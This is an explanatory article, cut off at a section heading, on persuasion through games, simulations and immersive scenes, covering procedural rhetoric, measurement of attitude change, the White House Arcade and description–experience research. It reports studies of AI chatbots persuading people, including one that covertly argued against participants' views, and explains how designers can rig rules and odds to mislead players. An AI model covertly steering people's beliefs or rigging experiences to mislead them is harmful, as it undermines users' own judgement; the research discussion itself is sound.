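# Persuasion through AI-generated games, simulations and immersive scenes

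## What is persuasion through an interactive experience?

Persuasion through an interactive experience means changing what people believe, value, intend or do by having them use something that responds to their actions, such as a video game, a simulation or a scene they can walk around in. Activists, charities, advertisers and public bodies have used such experiences for decades. For example, the city-building game EnerCities was made for the European Commission to improve young people's attitudes to saving energy. In My Cotton Picking Life, the player picks cotton in a field in Uzbekistan, click by click, until they are too bored to continue. Generative AI can now produce playable experiences like these on request.

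Much of the field's vocabulary comes from *Persuasive Games*, by the game designer and media scholar Ian Bogost. He holds that designers can argue through a game's rules as well as through its words and pictures, and he calls arguing through rules "procedural rhetoric".

### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion uses communication rather than force, usually to influence an attitude. In *The Key Features of Persuasive Games*, Jacobs, Jansz and de la Hera define an attitude as "a learned, global evaluation of an object (person, place or issue)", meaning how far someone is for or against it. Behaviour is what the person does, such as voting, donating or taking the bus. Attitudes and behaviour don't match often enough that a study of one is weak evidence about the other. For example, a player may finish a game about energy convinced that short showers are a good idea but keep taking long ones.

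Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or getting round their judgement. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a harmful subset of persuasion and contrasts it with rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons that the other person can weigh and reject. Deception, which means deliberately causing a false belief, is a special case of manipulation. The paper also distinguishes process harm from outcome harm. Process harm is the wrong of undermining someone's reasoning, whether or not the attempt succeeds. Outcome harm occurs only if the person's beliefs or actions change in a way that leaves them worse off. This distinction has some empirical support. Across nine experiments with 10,101 people, how often an AI model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how much it changed people's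 minds.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that there is no agreement on where manipulation begins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists counterexamples to the idea that manipulation must be secret. Nagging and guilt trips are visible to their targets, but most people would still call them manipulative. An appeal to emotion is also a poor test. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body work on viewers' feelings and may teach them nothing new, yet they are not obviously manipulative. This matters for games, which work largely by making players frustrated, proud or sorry. Some philosophers use trickery as the test, meaning an attempt to induce a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, a feeling out of proportion to its cause, or attention fixed on the wrong thing. Others use pressure that falls short of coercion.

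A game is not wrong under any of these accounts merely because it argues a case. My Cotton Picking Life shows text about forced labour in Uzbekistan, and a button marked "Alright, I've had enough" stays on the screen throughout. Players can see what the designer wants them to think, and they can quit, look up the facts or disagree. If a company sold the same game as a neutral farming simulator, with invented figures for wages and yields, players would have no reason to do any of this. People tend to discount a message when they know its author wants something from them. Concealment removes this defence, which is the main reason to count covert or deceptive influence as misuse.

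European regulators make a similar distinction. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the European Commission's guidelines on prohibited AI practices allow "lawful persuasion", which may appeal to emotions as well as reason if it explains the AI system's objectives and functioning. However, openness is not always enough, because *Recital 29*, an explanatory paragraph of the EU's AI Act, also covers techniques that people notice but cannot resist. It gives virtual reality as an example of a technology that could facilitate such techniques by allowing more control over the stimuli a person receives.

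Covert influence can be weak. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. One openly persuasive conversation shifted people's views about ten times as much as eight weeks of this treatment, partly because the covert chatbot never raised the subject with 40% of the people who had it.

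### Words, pictures and rules

In a small hypothetical game about getting to work, the player chooses the car or the bus each morning. The game's words are its captions and dialogue, and its images and sounds are the street, the weather and the horns. Its rules determine what the player can do, what happens as a result and what earns points. Each car trip adds traffic that makes the next day's drive a minute longer, while the bus has its own lane. After two weeks, a player who always drives is arriving late and losing points, though no caption has mentioned congestion.

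If the rules change so that traffic never builds up and the bus breaks down one day in three, the game becomes a case for driving, even though the script and drawings stay the same. Someone who checked only the text and screenshots would find no difference between the two versions.

Jacobs and colleagues use a finer scheme, with eleven dimensions in three groups. "Signs" are whatever reaches the senses, including touch. "Systems" tie the signs together through story, rules and cinematic technique. "Contexts" are the social, tactical, sensory and emotional conditions of play. The researchers applied the scheme to eleven free online games and found cases where these elements conflict. Poverty Is Not a Game tells a story of hardship about a teenager who has just become poor in a Belgian city, but the player cannot lose. The character can keep the boss waiting for an hour without losing the job.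 The researchers based these readings on playing the games themselves and did not measure what other players took away.

A game does not need graphics to have rules. In Survive125, a text game, the player is a single mother in India who makes one decision a day for thirty days, and sending a child to school or to fetch water affects both the present and the future. In Depression Quest, also told mainly in text, options become unavailable as the main character's depression deepens, though the player can still read them. The categories "text" and "interactive" therefore overlap. An essay has no rules of this kind. An ordinary chatbot conversation responds to the user, but usually nothing in it runs out or builds up as a result of the user's choices. A chatbot that hosts a text adventure conveys such rules through words.

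### Games, simulations, headsets and generated scenes

A serious game is one with a purpose beyond entertainment, such as teaching or health promotion. Persuasive games are serious games made mainly to change or reinforce players' attitudes, or to change their behavior. A simulation models how a system behaves and lets the user alter it, as in a flight trainer or an epidemic model with sliders. It doesn't need a score or a way to win, but it can still persuade because its builder decides which causes to include and how strong to make them.

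Virtual reality is a display method, usually a headset that tracks the wearer's head movements, and it can show a game, a simulation or a film. Researchers distinguish immersion, how fully the device surrounds the senses, from presence, the user's feeling of being in the depicted place. AI-generated scenes are places or events produced by an AI model. Some models produce ordinary game code and artwork, while "world models" generate the view frame by frame as the user moves. One product can belong to several of these categories.

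### How researchers measure persuasion

People who choose to play a game about poverty probably cared about poverty already, so comparing them with everyone else reveals little about the game's effect. Experimenters therefore choose at random who plays, so that with enough participants the groups start out alike on average.

Choosing what the control group should do is harder. A passive control group only fills in the questionnaires, while an active one also does another activity, and the choice of activity can change the result. For example, a study of 653 students in five countries found more favourable attitudes to energy saving among those who had played the game EnerCities than among those who had not. In *Measuring Effectiveness of Persuasive Games Using an Informative Control Condition*, Soekarjo and van Oostendorp (2015) later randomly assigned 46 university students to play the game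 or read a slideshow with screenshots from it and nearly the same information. The players' attitudes did not improve significantly more than the readers' did.

The two results are compatible. Comparing players with non-players tests whether playing changes attitudes at all, while comparing players with people who saw a matched slideshow tests whether the game adds anything to the information it contains. Any claim that games have a special power to persuade depends on the second comparison, which few researchers had made. Soekarjo and van Oostendorp found fifteen persuasive games with published tests of their effects. Eight of the tests had a control group, and in seven of those the control group received no information.

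Studies of AI chatbots use other kinds of active controls. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had their control group chat with an AI about a neutral, non-political subject, which excludes any effect of simply taking part in a conversation. Akbulut and colleagues had their control group read information cards that favoured one side. This is a harder test because it measures what a conversation adds to one-sided reading.

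Most experimenters ask for opinions before and after the interaction. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments on political attitudes, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, talked, and rated it again. According to the handbook of Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, the first rating is not essential in a randomised trial, because comparing only the final scores estimates the same quantity in theory. It makes the estimate more precise when people's two answers are closely related, but it may also reveal the study's purpose to participants.

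An opinion measured two minutes after play may not last, so better studies include a follow-up. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that was either favourable or balanced. Three weeks later, the favourable chatbot's effect was about 60% of its original size. Some researchers also measure behaviour directly. For example, Hackenburg and colleagues counted real donations to Save the Children.

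### Reading the numbers

Suppose 200 people take part in a trial of the commuting game, with half playing it and half playing an unrelated puzzle. Before play, both groups average 50 on a 0 to 100 scale of support for a new bus lane. Afterwards, the commuting group averages 57 and the puzzle group 52. The game's effect is the difference between the two gains, 7 minus 2, or 5 points.

A standardised mean difference divides the same gap by a measure of how much people differ from one another, usually the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance of a score from the average. If the standard deviation in this trial is 25 points, the standardised difference is 5 ÷ 25 = 0.2, which researchers conventionally call small. Among people whose views are closer together, with a standard deviation of 10, the same 5-point shift gives 0.5, or medium. A 3-point shift in that second population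 would give 0.3 and so look bigger than the 5-point shift in the first.

Converting one measure into the other requires a standard deviation, and there is more than one to choose from. JBI, which publishes guidance for evidence reviewers, lists three common formulas, including Cohen's d and Hedges' g, the d and g in most published results. Researchers may also divide by the standard deviation of people's scores or of the changes in those scores. In a worked example in Cochrane's handbook, the standard deviation is about 7 for the scores and 4.5 for the changes, so using the one for changes makes the same difference look about 50% larger.

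Sample size limits what a trial can detect. With 23 students in each group, the EnerCities comparison had about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.8 from the final scores alone, and would usually have missed one of 0.2. Its null result rules out a very large advantage for the game over the slideshow, but not a modest one. Large trials give more precise estimates. Hackenburg and colleagues found that elite debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points relative to the control group and that AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. The 95% confidence interval for that additional shift, meaning the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well, was 3.1 to 6.1 points.

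"Percentage points" can mean either a shift along a 0 to 100 scale or a change in the share of people who hold a view. Velez and colleagues report that their single open conversation had an effect of 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.49 points on a five-point scale, which is about 12 points on a 0 to 100 scale. The effect on the share of participants who supported a $1,500 monthly payment, one of the three questions behind the score, was 21 percentage points. Many participants needed to move only a little to cross from "neutral" to "support". A table in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists a 12-point change in agreement with policies next to a 40-point rise in the rate of errors people made at a task, with a note that the studies measured their effects in different ways.

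## How can the rules of a game make an argument?

A game's rules can make an argument because they determine what causes what in the game. If the game is about something real, its rules amount to claims about how that thing works.

Bogost's *Procedural Rhetoric*, the first chapter of *Persuasive Games* (2007), opens with Tenure, a 1975 simulation of a teacher's first year in a secondary school. In one session, a good student called Jack kept arriving late. Bogost chose to talk to him privately, which pleased the principal, and learned that the maths teacher was keeping the class past the bell. He then had to confront the colleague, complain to the principal or make Jack accept the discipline, and each option risked upsetting someone. Bogost takes Tenure as an argument that staff politics get in the way of teaching, and players encounter that argument by trying to teach.

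Procedural rhetoric, as the chapter defines it, can use any process, including one that doesn't run on a computer. One of Bogost's examples is a shop that accepts returns for fourteen days. A customer may persuade a clerk to accept a return on day fifteen, but a website that compares two dates will reject it. Computers suit this kind of argument because they apply a rule the same way every time, and a player can't negotiate an exception.

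### A worked example

Take an invented game about a city's crime budget. The player splits 10 points between police patrols (p) and youth services (s), and the game then shows a crime score:

crime = 100 − a·p − b·s

The designer chooses a and b, which determine how much crime each point of spending removes. With a = 6 and b = 2, spending everything on patrols leaves crime at 100 − 60 = 40, while spending everything on youth services leaves it at 100 − 20 = 80. After a few rounds the player will conclude that patrols work better. If the designer swaps the two numbers, spending everything on patrols leaves crime at 80 and spending everything on services leaves it at 40, which reverses the lesson without changing any of the words on the screen.

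Since s is always 10 − p, the first version simplifies to crime = 80 − 4p, so each point moved from services to patrols cuts crime by 4. An even split gives 60 in both versions, so a player who divides the money evenly and plays only once sees no argument about which policy is better. The player has to compare one attempt with another to see it.

Other claims remain after the swap. Only crime counts, so wrongful stops and lost trust caused by patrols don't affect the result. The budget never grows. Because the formula adds two separate effects, the best policy is always to spend the whole budget on one side. A designer who thought that police and youth workers are more effective together could write crime = 100 − 2p − 2s − 1.6·p·s, which gives 80 at either extreme and 40 for an even split.

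None of these numbers is based on evidence, so a player can master the game without learning anything about crime. If an essayist wrote that patrols work three times as well as youth services, readers could ask for the source, but in the game the same ratio looks like something the player has discovered.

### The space of moves and the missing premise

In *The Rhetoric of Video Games*, Bogost (2008) borrows a definition of play from the designers Katie Salen and Eric Zimmerman: "the free space of movement within a more rigid structure". They give the example of the slack in a steering wheel before the gears catch. A game's "possibility space" is everything its rules allow a player to do, and playing means exploring it. The crime game has a tiny possibility space, with only eleven ways to split the points in whole numbers. None of them includes street lighting or housing, so players can't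 discover that those would have worked.

Bogost defends such omissions in *Procedural Rhetoric*, arguing that games become vivid through abstraction, by modelling the part of a system that the designer wants people to look at. He applies this even to Grand Theft Auto III, which reviewers praised for letting players do anything. Players can get in and out of cars, but they can't hold a conversation with a passer-by.

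Bogost describes the player's part using Aristotle's term "enthymeme", an argument with one step left out for the audience to supply. He suggests that a video game could be seen as "a system of nested enthymemes", which the player completes by acting. In the crime game, the score supplies the premise that the city should do whatever cuts crime most. The unstated premise is that patrols cut crime most, and a player who works this out draws the conclusion by moving money into patrols.

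An orator's listeners usually fill the gap in an argument with something they already believe, whereas a player can fill it with results that the designer made up. That gives the designer more power, but only if players can see the link between what they did and what happened. Bogost cites Balance of the Planet as a game where that link is weak. It has a rich model of global ecology but awkward controls, so players struggle to keep track of their own decisions, let alone see the combined effects.

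Bogost has also made games of this kind for clients. In 2004 the Illinois House Republicans commissioned Take Back Illinois, which Bogost designed to present their positions in a state election. In the part about medical malpractice, players send sick citizens to doctors' offices before they infect their neighbours. Players can also change the maximum that courts can award for non-economic damages. If the limit stays high, insurance rates stay high too, doctors leave the state and their offices go dark. Players can't win without lowering it. Bogost says that the game does not "brainwash" anyone, because players come to understand the candidates' position and may then reject it. Players are free to reject it, but those who test the opposite policy in the game can learn only that it fails in a model commissioned by its opponents.

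### Difficulty, permission and goals

The game designer and researcher Gonzalo Frasca had worked out much of this a few years earlier. His *Simulation versus Narrative* (2003) contrasts simulations, which can turn out differently each time someone plays them, with stories, whose events are fixed.

Frasca's main example is a strike. In Émile Zola's novel *Germinal* the miners lose, and in Ken Loach's film *Bread and Roses* the janitors win. Either story can show that a strike may succeed or fail, but one sequence of events is a poor way to show how likely success is. Frasca imagines a strategy game in which the player organises the strike, the boss may call the police and spies may infiltrate the union. The designer can make victory easy, rare or mostly a matter of luck. A designer who makes the game extremely hard expresses a belief about how society works without stating it.

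The crime game can do the same. Suppose the player wins by getting crime down to 50. With a = 6 and b = 2, the player must put at least 8 points into patrols, so any more balanced policy loses. If the target is 39, every policy loses, and the game becomes an argument that the problem is hopeless or that the budget is too small. Take Back Illinois also used difficulty in this way. In its schools section, players taught each district by keying in a memory sequence that stood for the local educational standard. Remembering four or five sequences at once was annoying, and the campaign used that annoyance to argue for a common standard.

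Frasca separates several places where a designer's views can enter a game:

- **Representation** covers characters, settings and scripted events. Changing the characters' appearance could turn the shooter Quake into a fight between Israelis and Palestinians without touching a rule.
- **Manipulation rules** set what players can do. The Sims allows same-sex relationships but does not require them, and a conservative designer could have left them out.
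- **Goal rules** set what players must do to win. Players of Grand Theft Auto III can kill sex workers for money, but a game in which they had to would make a very different statement.
- **Meta-rules** set how far players may change the game itself, for example with a level editor.

Frasca thinks manipulation rules persuade better than goal rules because they are subtler. This is a reasonable guess, but he doesn't test it in the essay. A rule that players don't notice might equally have no effect on them.

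### The McDonald's Videogame, rule by rule

The McDonald's Videogame, a satire by the Italian art collective Molleindustria, is one of the games Bogost analyzes in most detail. The player runs four parts of a burger company at once.

In the pasture, the company needs land for cattle and soy, but fields are limited. The player can get more by bribing the local governor to hand over the population's cropland, by bulldozing rainforest or by clearing indigenous settlements. Overworked soil eventually dies, which angers environmentalists.

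In the game's slaughterhouse, growth hormones fatten cows faster but offend health critics. Feed made from animal by-products is cheap but makes disease more likely. The player can remove a sick cow and lose the meat, or leave it in and risk complaints and fines.

The restaurant needs enough burgers to meet demand, and firing bad employees draws complaints from a local politician. At headquarters, the player can pay to ease most of these problems. Corrupting a climatologist, for example, reduces later complaints, but the player has to keep paying.

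The game's case against the company comes from how its rules connect, since no single rule makes much of an argument. Every cheap way to produce more meat creates opponents who can be bought off, but that expense increases the pressure to produce more meat. According to Bogost, players who want to last must use hormones, coerce poor countries and lobby. They are also strongly tempted to do worse, such as destroying villages, for gains that turn out to be marginal. He concludes that the game presents some corruption as necessary to the business and the rest as greed.

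This is no better evidence about the fast-food industry than the crime game's a = 6 is about crime. Molleindustria set out to criticise the company and wrote rules under which clean management fails. Players can look up whether beef producers really clear rainforest, but they can't find out by playing. Bogost's account is one expert's interpretation, and other players may have interpreted the game differently.

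### The White House Arcade

On 3 September 2026 the White House published on its official website *Arcade* (2026), a page of five browser games that promote President Trump's agenda. The table draws on descriptions in Jeyaretnam's *White House 'Arcade' Invites Players to 'Build the Wall'* (2026), Fortune (2026) and UnHerd (2026).

| Game | Model | What the rules reward | What theme and wording add |
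|---|---|---|---|
| Build the Wall | Tetris | Stacking pieces well under pressure | The pieces form a border wall against "the coming horde" |
| Rio Run | Snake | Steering into figures to collect them | The figures are migrants in orange jumpsuits, collected for deportation |
| Supply Line | Tapper | Rejecting the wrong items on a moving line | The items are school lunches, judged by "Make America Healthy Again" standards |
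| Flappy Bill | Flappy Bird | Keeping a bird in the air | The bird is a bald eagle carrying legislation over the National Mall |
| Trump Savings Tycoon | None named | Catching flying cash and gold bars | The money fills children's "Trump Accounts", investment accounts for newborns |

Most of the political content is in the last column. If apples replaced the migrants in Rio Run, it would be ordinary Snake. Trump Savings Tycoon promotes an investment account but tests quick reflexes, which have nothing to do with investing. To make a case for the accounts through its rules, the game would have to include time, with a deposit, years of growth and perhaps a crash. Supply Line comes closest to having a rule about its subject, because players must learn which foods the standard rejects, but sorting the foods gives them no reason to think the standard is right.

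The moves a game gives its player convey some of its message. In Build the Wall, anyone who gets past counts against the player, and in Rio Run a migrant is something to collect. Neither game counts letting a person in as a success. The designers took this structure from existing games about blocks and a snake, but it gains a meaning when the objects are people.

One rule in Build the Wall works against the game's theme. De La Garza (2026), in *White House launches arcade game where players ‘deport’ people*, quotes a report by the celebrity news site TMZ that players lose if too many attackers get past or if the wall gets too high. The second condition comes from Tetris, where players lose when the stack gets too high, and here it penalizes them for building a tall border wall.

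Press reports disagree about whom the Rio Run figure depicts, though this doesn't affect the game's rules. Fortune and De La Garza described a likeness of Trump. Cartoon Brew and UnHerd named Tom Homan, the administration's "border czar", and Gizmodo said it was "apparently" him.

In ABC News' *White House launches Arcade.gov with computer game that lets players 'deport' migrants* (2026), a White House official described the site as a way to tell the story of the president's accomplishments. The official also wanted to contrast "a culture of fun and winning" with the Democrats' "dark socialist vision". Representative Jasmine Crockett, a Texas Democrat, replied that the White House should spend less time playing and more time governing. A critic at Cartoon Brew called two of the games "openly racist propaganda" and objected that the word "horde" presents migrants as an invading swarm. The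 Tetris Company said it had no part in the project and took copyright infringement seriously.

It is not known whether AI had any role in making the games. The White House did not answer when ABC News asked whether it had hired contractors or spent public money. Gizmodo suggested that someone had made the games in minutes with a large language model, but called this "pure speculation".

### Borrowed rules

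*In the White House's retro arcade games, the Trump administration always loses* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, points out that in the Arcade the seed oils eventually get through and the border wall eventually falls. If rules are claims, then Build the Wall is an argument that border walls don't work, which is unlikely to be what the White House wanted. A sceptic could go further and say that the game's rules make no claim about walls at all, because the same rules would fit blocks or anything else that stacks.

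Bogost had already made part of this complaint. In Congo Jones and the Raiders of the Lost Bark, sponsored by the Rainforest Foundation, a monkey dodges flying chainsaws to reach and defeat the president of the World Bank. Bogost notes that players learn nothing about why or how to oppose the bank. The designers took a Super Mario-style platform game and changed the pictures. He is just as dismissive of P.o.N.G., a copy of Pong that replaces the ball with words such as "neoliberalism". So his theory doesn't require every political game to argue through its rules, and under it much of the Arcade counts as pictures and slogans attached to rules taken from other games.

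Some borrowed rules do suit their new subject. In Tax Invaders, a Republican game from 2004, George W. Bush shoots at taxes in the manner of Space Invaders. Molleindustria's *Notes on Tax Evaders*, drawing on Bogost, explains that the enemy in Space Invaders is foreign and evil, and force is the only answer, which fits a conservative view of taxes as theft by an outside power. Years after Tax Invaders, Molleindustria's designer used the same arcade game for a campaign against corporate tax evasion. The designer changed some rules, so that corporations rise out of the city and recovered tax revenue restores social services, but kept the gun and was unhappy with the result. The notes call the Space Invaders model a "lousy representation of collective action" and conclude that different ideas require different forms.

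Matching the genre isn't enough to make a strong argument either. John McCain's 2008 campaign released Pork Invaders, in which a McCain ship fires vetoes at pigs that stand for wasteful spending. An article in Game Developer judged it better produced than Tax Invaders but "considerably less sophisticated as political speech".

The best reply to the objection that the wall always falls is that players know the convention. People who play Tetris expect to lose eventually and treat the score, not the ending, as the result. Defeat also had a commercial purpose in coin-operated arcades, because customers can play a game that is too easy for a long time without paying again, according to a design textbook quoted by Bogost. A regular player will probably see nothing political in the ending, but someone who has never played Tetris might well agree with Reason. This reply means the White House isn't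 arguing against its own wall, but it creates a problem for the theory, since the same rule now means different things to people with different experience.

A borrowed game can also serve as publicity, whatever its rules are. In 2003 Bogost and Frasca designed The Howard Dean for Iowa Game, the first official video game of a US presidential candidate. Bogost observes that the game's existence alone helped associate Dean with technology. The official's line about "fun and winning" and the promotional video, which UnHerd describes as a series of parodies of Xbox, PlayStation and other brands, suggest a similar purpose for the Arcade.

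### Who makes the meaning?

In *Against Procedurality* (2011), Miguel Sicart criticizes the theory for giving players too small a role. He says "proceduralists", among whom he counts Bogost and several game designers, treat players as mere "activators of the process" and believe a game means what its designer put into the rules, regardless of who plays it, when and where. Sicart wants critics to study play itself, which can be creative and can develop in ways the designer never planned.

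Sicart's best evidence comes from designers who relied on rules to convey meaning but also explained their games in writing. Rod Humble made The Marriage, an abstract game, to explain marriage through its rules alone, then published an explanation of the rules and their meaning on the game's website. Jason Rohrer said that his game Passage was open to many interpretations, but he also published an author's statement. Sicart asks why anyone would need such a statement if the rules contain the meaning.

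First Person Scholar's *In Defense of Procedurality* rejects the charge that procedural rhetoric ignores players or neglects story and aesthetics, and Bogost's own writing supports this defence. He thinks a game's meaning lies in the gap between its rules and the player's own view. In Animal Crossing, a gentle game about village life, players take out a loan to enlarge their house, buy furniture to fill it, run out of room and borrow again. Tom Nook, the shopkeeper who collects the payments, uses them to turn a shack into a department store. Bogost thinks some players will come away keener on property and others will start to question the whole cycle, so his theory leaves room for players to respond to the same rules in different ways.

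Sicart is right that rules rarely mean much on their own. The formula in the crime game is about crime only because the screen shows the words "patrols" and "crime". With other labels, the same formula could be about fertiliser. The Marriage had few such cues, which may be why Humble felt he needed to explain it. *Proceduralist Readings* sets out a method that requires critics to argue explicitly for why a game carries a meaning and to show where each part of the argument came from. Critics who used it would have to admit how much of a reading comes from the labels, the genre or their own politics.

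But the rules limit what players can find. With a = 6 and b = 2, youth services can't beat patrols, however creatively someone plays. Players can still disbelieve the result, laugh at it or write an angry review.

### Playing against the rules

*The judgment of procedural rhetoric*, a Georgia Tech thesis, argues that players respond to a designer's intended argument by forming "a personal ruleset", their own code for how to play, and that this changes the argument as they go. In the McDonald's game, for example, one player might run the company as decently as possible, while another might destroy the rainforest for fun.

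Players who defy a game sometimes learn the designer's point anyway. If Bogost has read the McDonald's game correctly, a player who tries to manage the business decently fails, and so learns from experience that the business punishes decency. Designers can also build in a response to defiance. In America's Army, a recruiting game that the US Army released in 2002, players who turn a weapon on their drill sergeant go straight to a cell, and repeat offenders can lose their character. Bogost considers this a convincing argument for the chain of command. It is harder to persuade a player who enjoys flattening the rainforest, because the rules may make that strategy unprofitable but can't make anyone disapprove of it.

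Misunderstanding is a separate problem that can begin with the designer. In *Procedural Rhetorics*, Matt King describes the prototype of Rhetorical Peaks, a teaching game he helped develop at the University of Texas at Austin. One quest was supposed to teach *ethos*, a speaker's credibility with an audience. To win over a raven in a damaged forest, players had to find a wardrobe and put on clothes that suggested concern for the environment. King recognised that this rule reduced credibility to dressing like one's audience, and remarked that some ravens might trust a player less for faking it.

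Critics can also disagree about what a finished game argues. Many condemned Bully, a 2006 game set in a boarding school, for glorifying bullying. Bogost interprets it in almost the opposite way, because players spend most of their time defending weaker students from bullies and jocks.

Players can misread a game's argument, just as readers can misread an essay. A designer can reduce this risk by narrowing the goal, as in Take Back Illinois, where only one policy wins, but players may then notice that the game is rigged and stop taking its lesson seriously. Researchers can work out what the rules allow and reward by reading the game closely. To learn what players believe afterward, they have to ask the players, preferably in an experiment with a control group.

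## Why might living through something persuade differently from being told it?

Suppose people who play the hypothetical commuting game end up keener on the new bus lane than people who read a leaflet with the same facts. Psychologists could explain this in several ways: watching delays build up may teach players more than reading about them, players may be too absorbed to argue back, or they may not notice that anyone is trying to persuade them. The explanations differ on when a game should do better than a leaflet, and several give reasons to expect it to do worse. The evidence is strongest for the first explanation, learning from outcomes. Much of the evidence for the others comes from experiments with written or spoken messages, so applying it to games takes some guesswork.

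### Learning from outcomes

People can find out how often a medicine causes nausea by reading the leaflet or by watching many patients take it. The two methods often lead to different decisions, even when the leaflet is accurate. Psychologists call this difference the description–experience gap.

In the usual experiment, people choose between a certain $3 and a gamble that pays $4 with a probability of 80% and otherwise nothing, which is worth $3.20 on average. One group reads these odds. The other group sees two boxes and draws sample outcomes from each, as often as they like, before making one choice that counts. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig) cites a 2004 experiment in which 36% of the people who read the odds took the gamble, compared with 88% of those who sampled. When the gamble was a 10%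 chance of $32, also worth $3.20 on average, the pattern reversed, and 48% of readers took it compared with 20% of samplers. In both cases, the readers gave more weight to the unlikely outcome than the samplers did.

Wulff and colleagues pooled the original data from many such studies, covering more than 6,000 participants and 70,000 choices. The two groups' choices differed by 9.7 percentage points on average, in the expected direction. The gap was about 20 points when one option was certain, but it almost disappeared on the simpler of two measures when both options were gambles. How much experience sways people therefore depends on what they are choosing between.

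The gap arose mainly because people stopped sampling too soon. When one option was certain, they typically drew 14 times in all. Someone who splits those draws evenly takes seven from the gamble, and has a 0.8⁷, or 21%, chance of seeing it pay out every time. The chance of never seeing the $32 prize in seven draws is 0.9⁷, or 48%. But some of the gap remained even when people's samples closely matched the true odds, so stopping too soon doesn't explain all of it.

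A game can mislead its players even if its odds are accurate. If a simulated town has a 1% chance of flooding each year, about 82% of people who play through twenty simulated years will never see a flood. They may conclude that flood defences are a waste of money, while people who read the 1% figure in a leaflet could become more worried than they need to be. Telling people about a rare danger may therefore warn them better than letting them play.

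### Experience as a teaching aid

Experience can also correct mistakes that descriptions do not. Hogarth and Soyer (2011), in *Sequentially Simulated Outcomes*, had people answer seven well-known probability problems with and without watching a simulation produce outcomes one at a time. After the simulation, even people with little grasp of statistics answered accurately, and many preferred learning this way.

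In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with nothing behind it and offers to swap the contestant's door for the remaining one. Most people think swapping makes no difference, but it wins two times in three. The explanation is hard to accept, whereas anyone who plays fifty rounds can see that swapping wins more often.

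People who learn something by living through it may still not understand why it is true. Derks, Franco-Watkins and Dougherty (2003), in *Reasoning in the Monty Hall problem*, found that practice with a similar card game led people to switch their choice but did not improve their understanding of the problem. A player could likewise leave a persuasive game firmly believing a conclusion without knowing the assumptions behind it, which would make it harder to check.

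In *The Role of Experience Sampling and Graphical Displays*, Kaufmann, Weber and Haisley (2013) asked participants to divide an experimental portfolio between a risky fund and a risk-free one. Before choosing, participants learned about the funds from numbers, from a graph, by sampling possible returns, or from a "risk tool" that combined all three. Those who sampled returns or used the tool put more into the risky fund. People who invested more in that fund also tended to think a loss was less likely.

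This is persuasion of a kind, although nobody told the participants anything false or recommended a fund. An adviser could call the tool good education, because many savers are too frightened of shares. A firm that earns higher fees on risky funds would also have a financial reason to favour it.

Medical researchers have made similar comparisons, with mixed results. For *Vaccination Intention Following Receipt of Vaccine Information Through Interactive Simulation vs Text* (2023), Wegwarth, Mansmann and colleagues surveyed 1,255 unvaccinated adults in Germany who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Those who used an interactive simulation of the vaccine's benefits and harms became more willing to have it than those who read the same information. The study did not measure whether participants later got vaccinated.

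In *Educating physicians on strong opioids by descriptive versus simulated-experience formats*, researchers randomly gave 600 German doctors either a simulation or a "fact box", a short table of benefits and harms. Both groups improved about equally at estimating the drugs' effects, but the doctors who had used the simulation later reported prescribing opioids less. In a parallel trial with 300 pharmacists, *Educating Pharmacists on the Risks of Strong Opioids*, those who read the fact box gave accurate figures more often than those who used the simulation. Simulated experience may therefore change what people do without teaching them more than a table would. However, the doctors' trials were exploratory and relied on what doctors said they had prescribed.

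### Whoever sets the frequencies sets the lesson

All these simulations showed people realistic odds. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) explains what happens when experience is unrepresentative. It calls a learning environment "kind" if what people see while learning matches the situation in which they will apply what they learned, and "wicked" if it doesn't. One example is an early twentieth-century New York doctor known for spotting typhoid before symptoms were obvious. The doctor examined patients by feeling their tongues with unwashed hands, which infected them, so the diagnosis always proved correct.

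People usually assume that what they have seen is typical. Most don't ask whether any cases are missing, and correcting for missing cases is difficult even for someone who knows they are missing. *Kind and Wicked Experience in Marketing Management* (Hogarth and Soyer, 2016) argues that people typically neither notice nor question the conditions in which they learn, so experience can teach them false beliefs.

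The designer of a game controls those conditions completely. Suppose that real buses break down one morning in fifty. If the commuting game used that rate, about 82% of players would see no breakdown in ten mornings. If the designer set the rate at one in three instead, fewer than 2% would see none, and the average player would see more than three. Players can't tell from the game which rate is right. *Communicating forecasts* (Hogarth and Soyer, 2015) points out that people are good at estimating frequencies from plentiful, unbiased feedback, but in a rigged game this skill only helps them estimate the game's rate, which is wrong for real buses.

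Online casinos offer a real example of rigged experience influencing people. Tahnee Frahn, a psychology student at the University of Adelaide, told Medical Xpress (2013) that earlier research had found free practice modes with unrealistically high returns, which stopped when customers played for money. Frahn tested the effect on 128 young people, who used a simulated gambling site in practice mode and then in "real" mode. *Exposure to free play modes in simulated online gaming* (2014) reports that those who had practised with inflated payouts placed higher bets afterwards, while pop-up messages encouraging participants to play had no significant effect.

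But the inflated payouts didn't make people play for longer, and the paper describes the increase in risk-taking as short-term. Gamblers can also discover their mistake when the real machine starts taking their money. Someone who has played a rigged game about crime or immigration may never get such feedback.

This explanation predicts that players' beliefs will follow the frequencies they saw. It would count against the explanation if people who played the one-in-fifty and one-in-three versions of the commuting game came away with the same view of buses. Most of the existing evidence is narrower. *The future of decisions from experience* (Olschewski et al., 2023) notes that experimenters have mostly used a simplified task in which people choose repeatedly between two options and see numbers. A voter with existing opinions about the police might discount a game's results in a way that someone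 with no opinion about two unlabelled boxes would not.

### Not noticing the attempt

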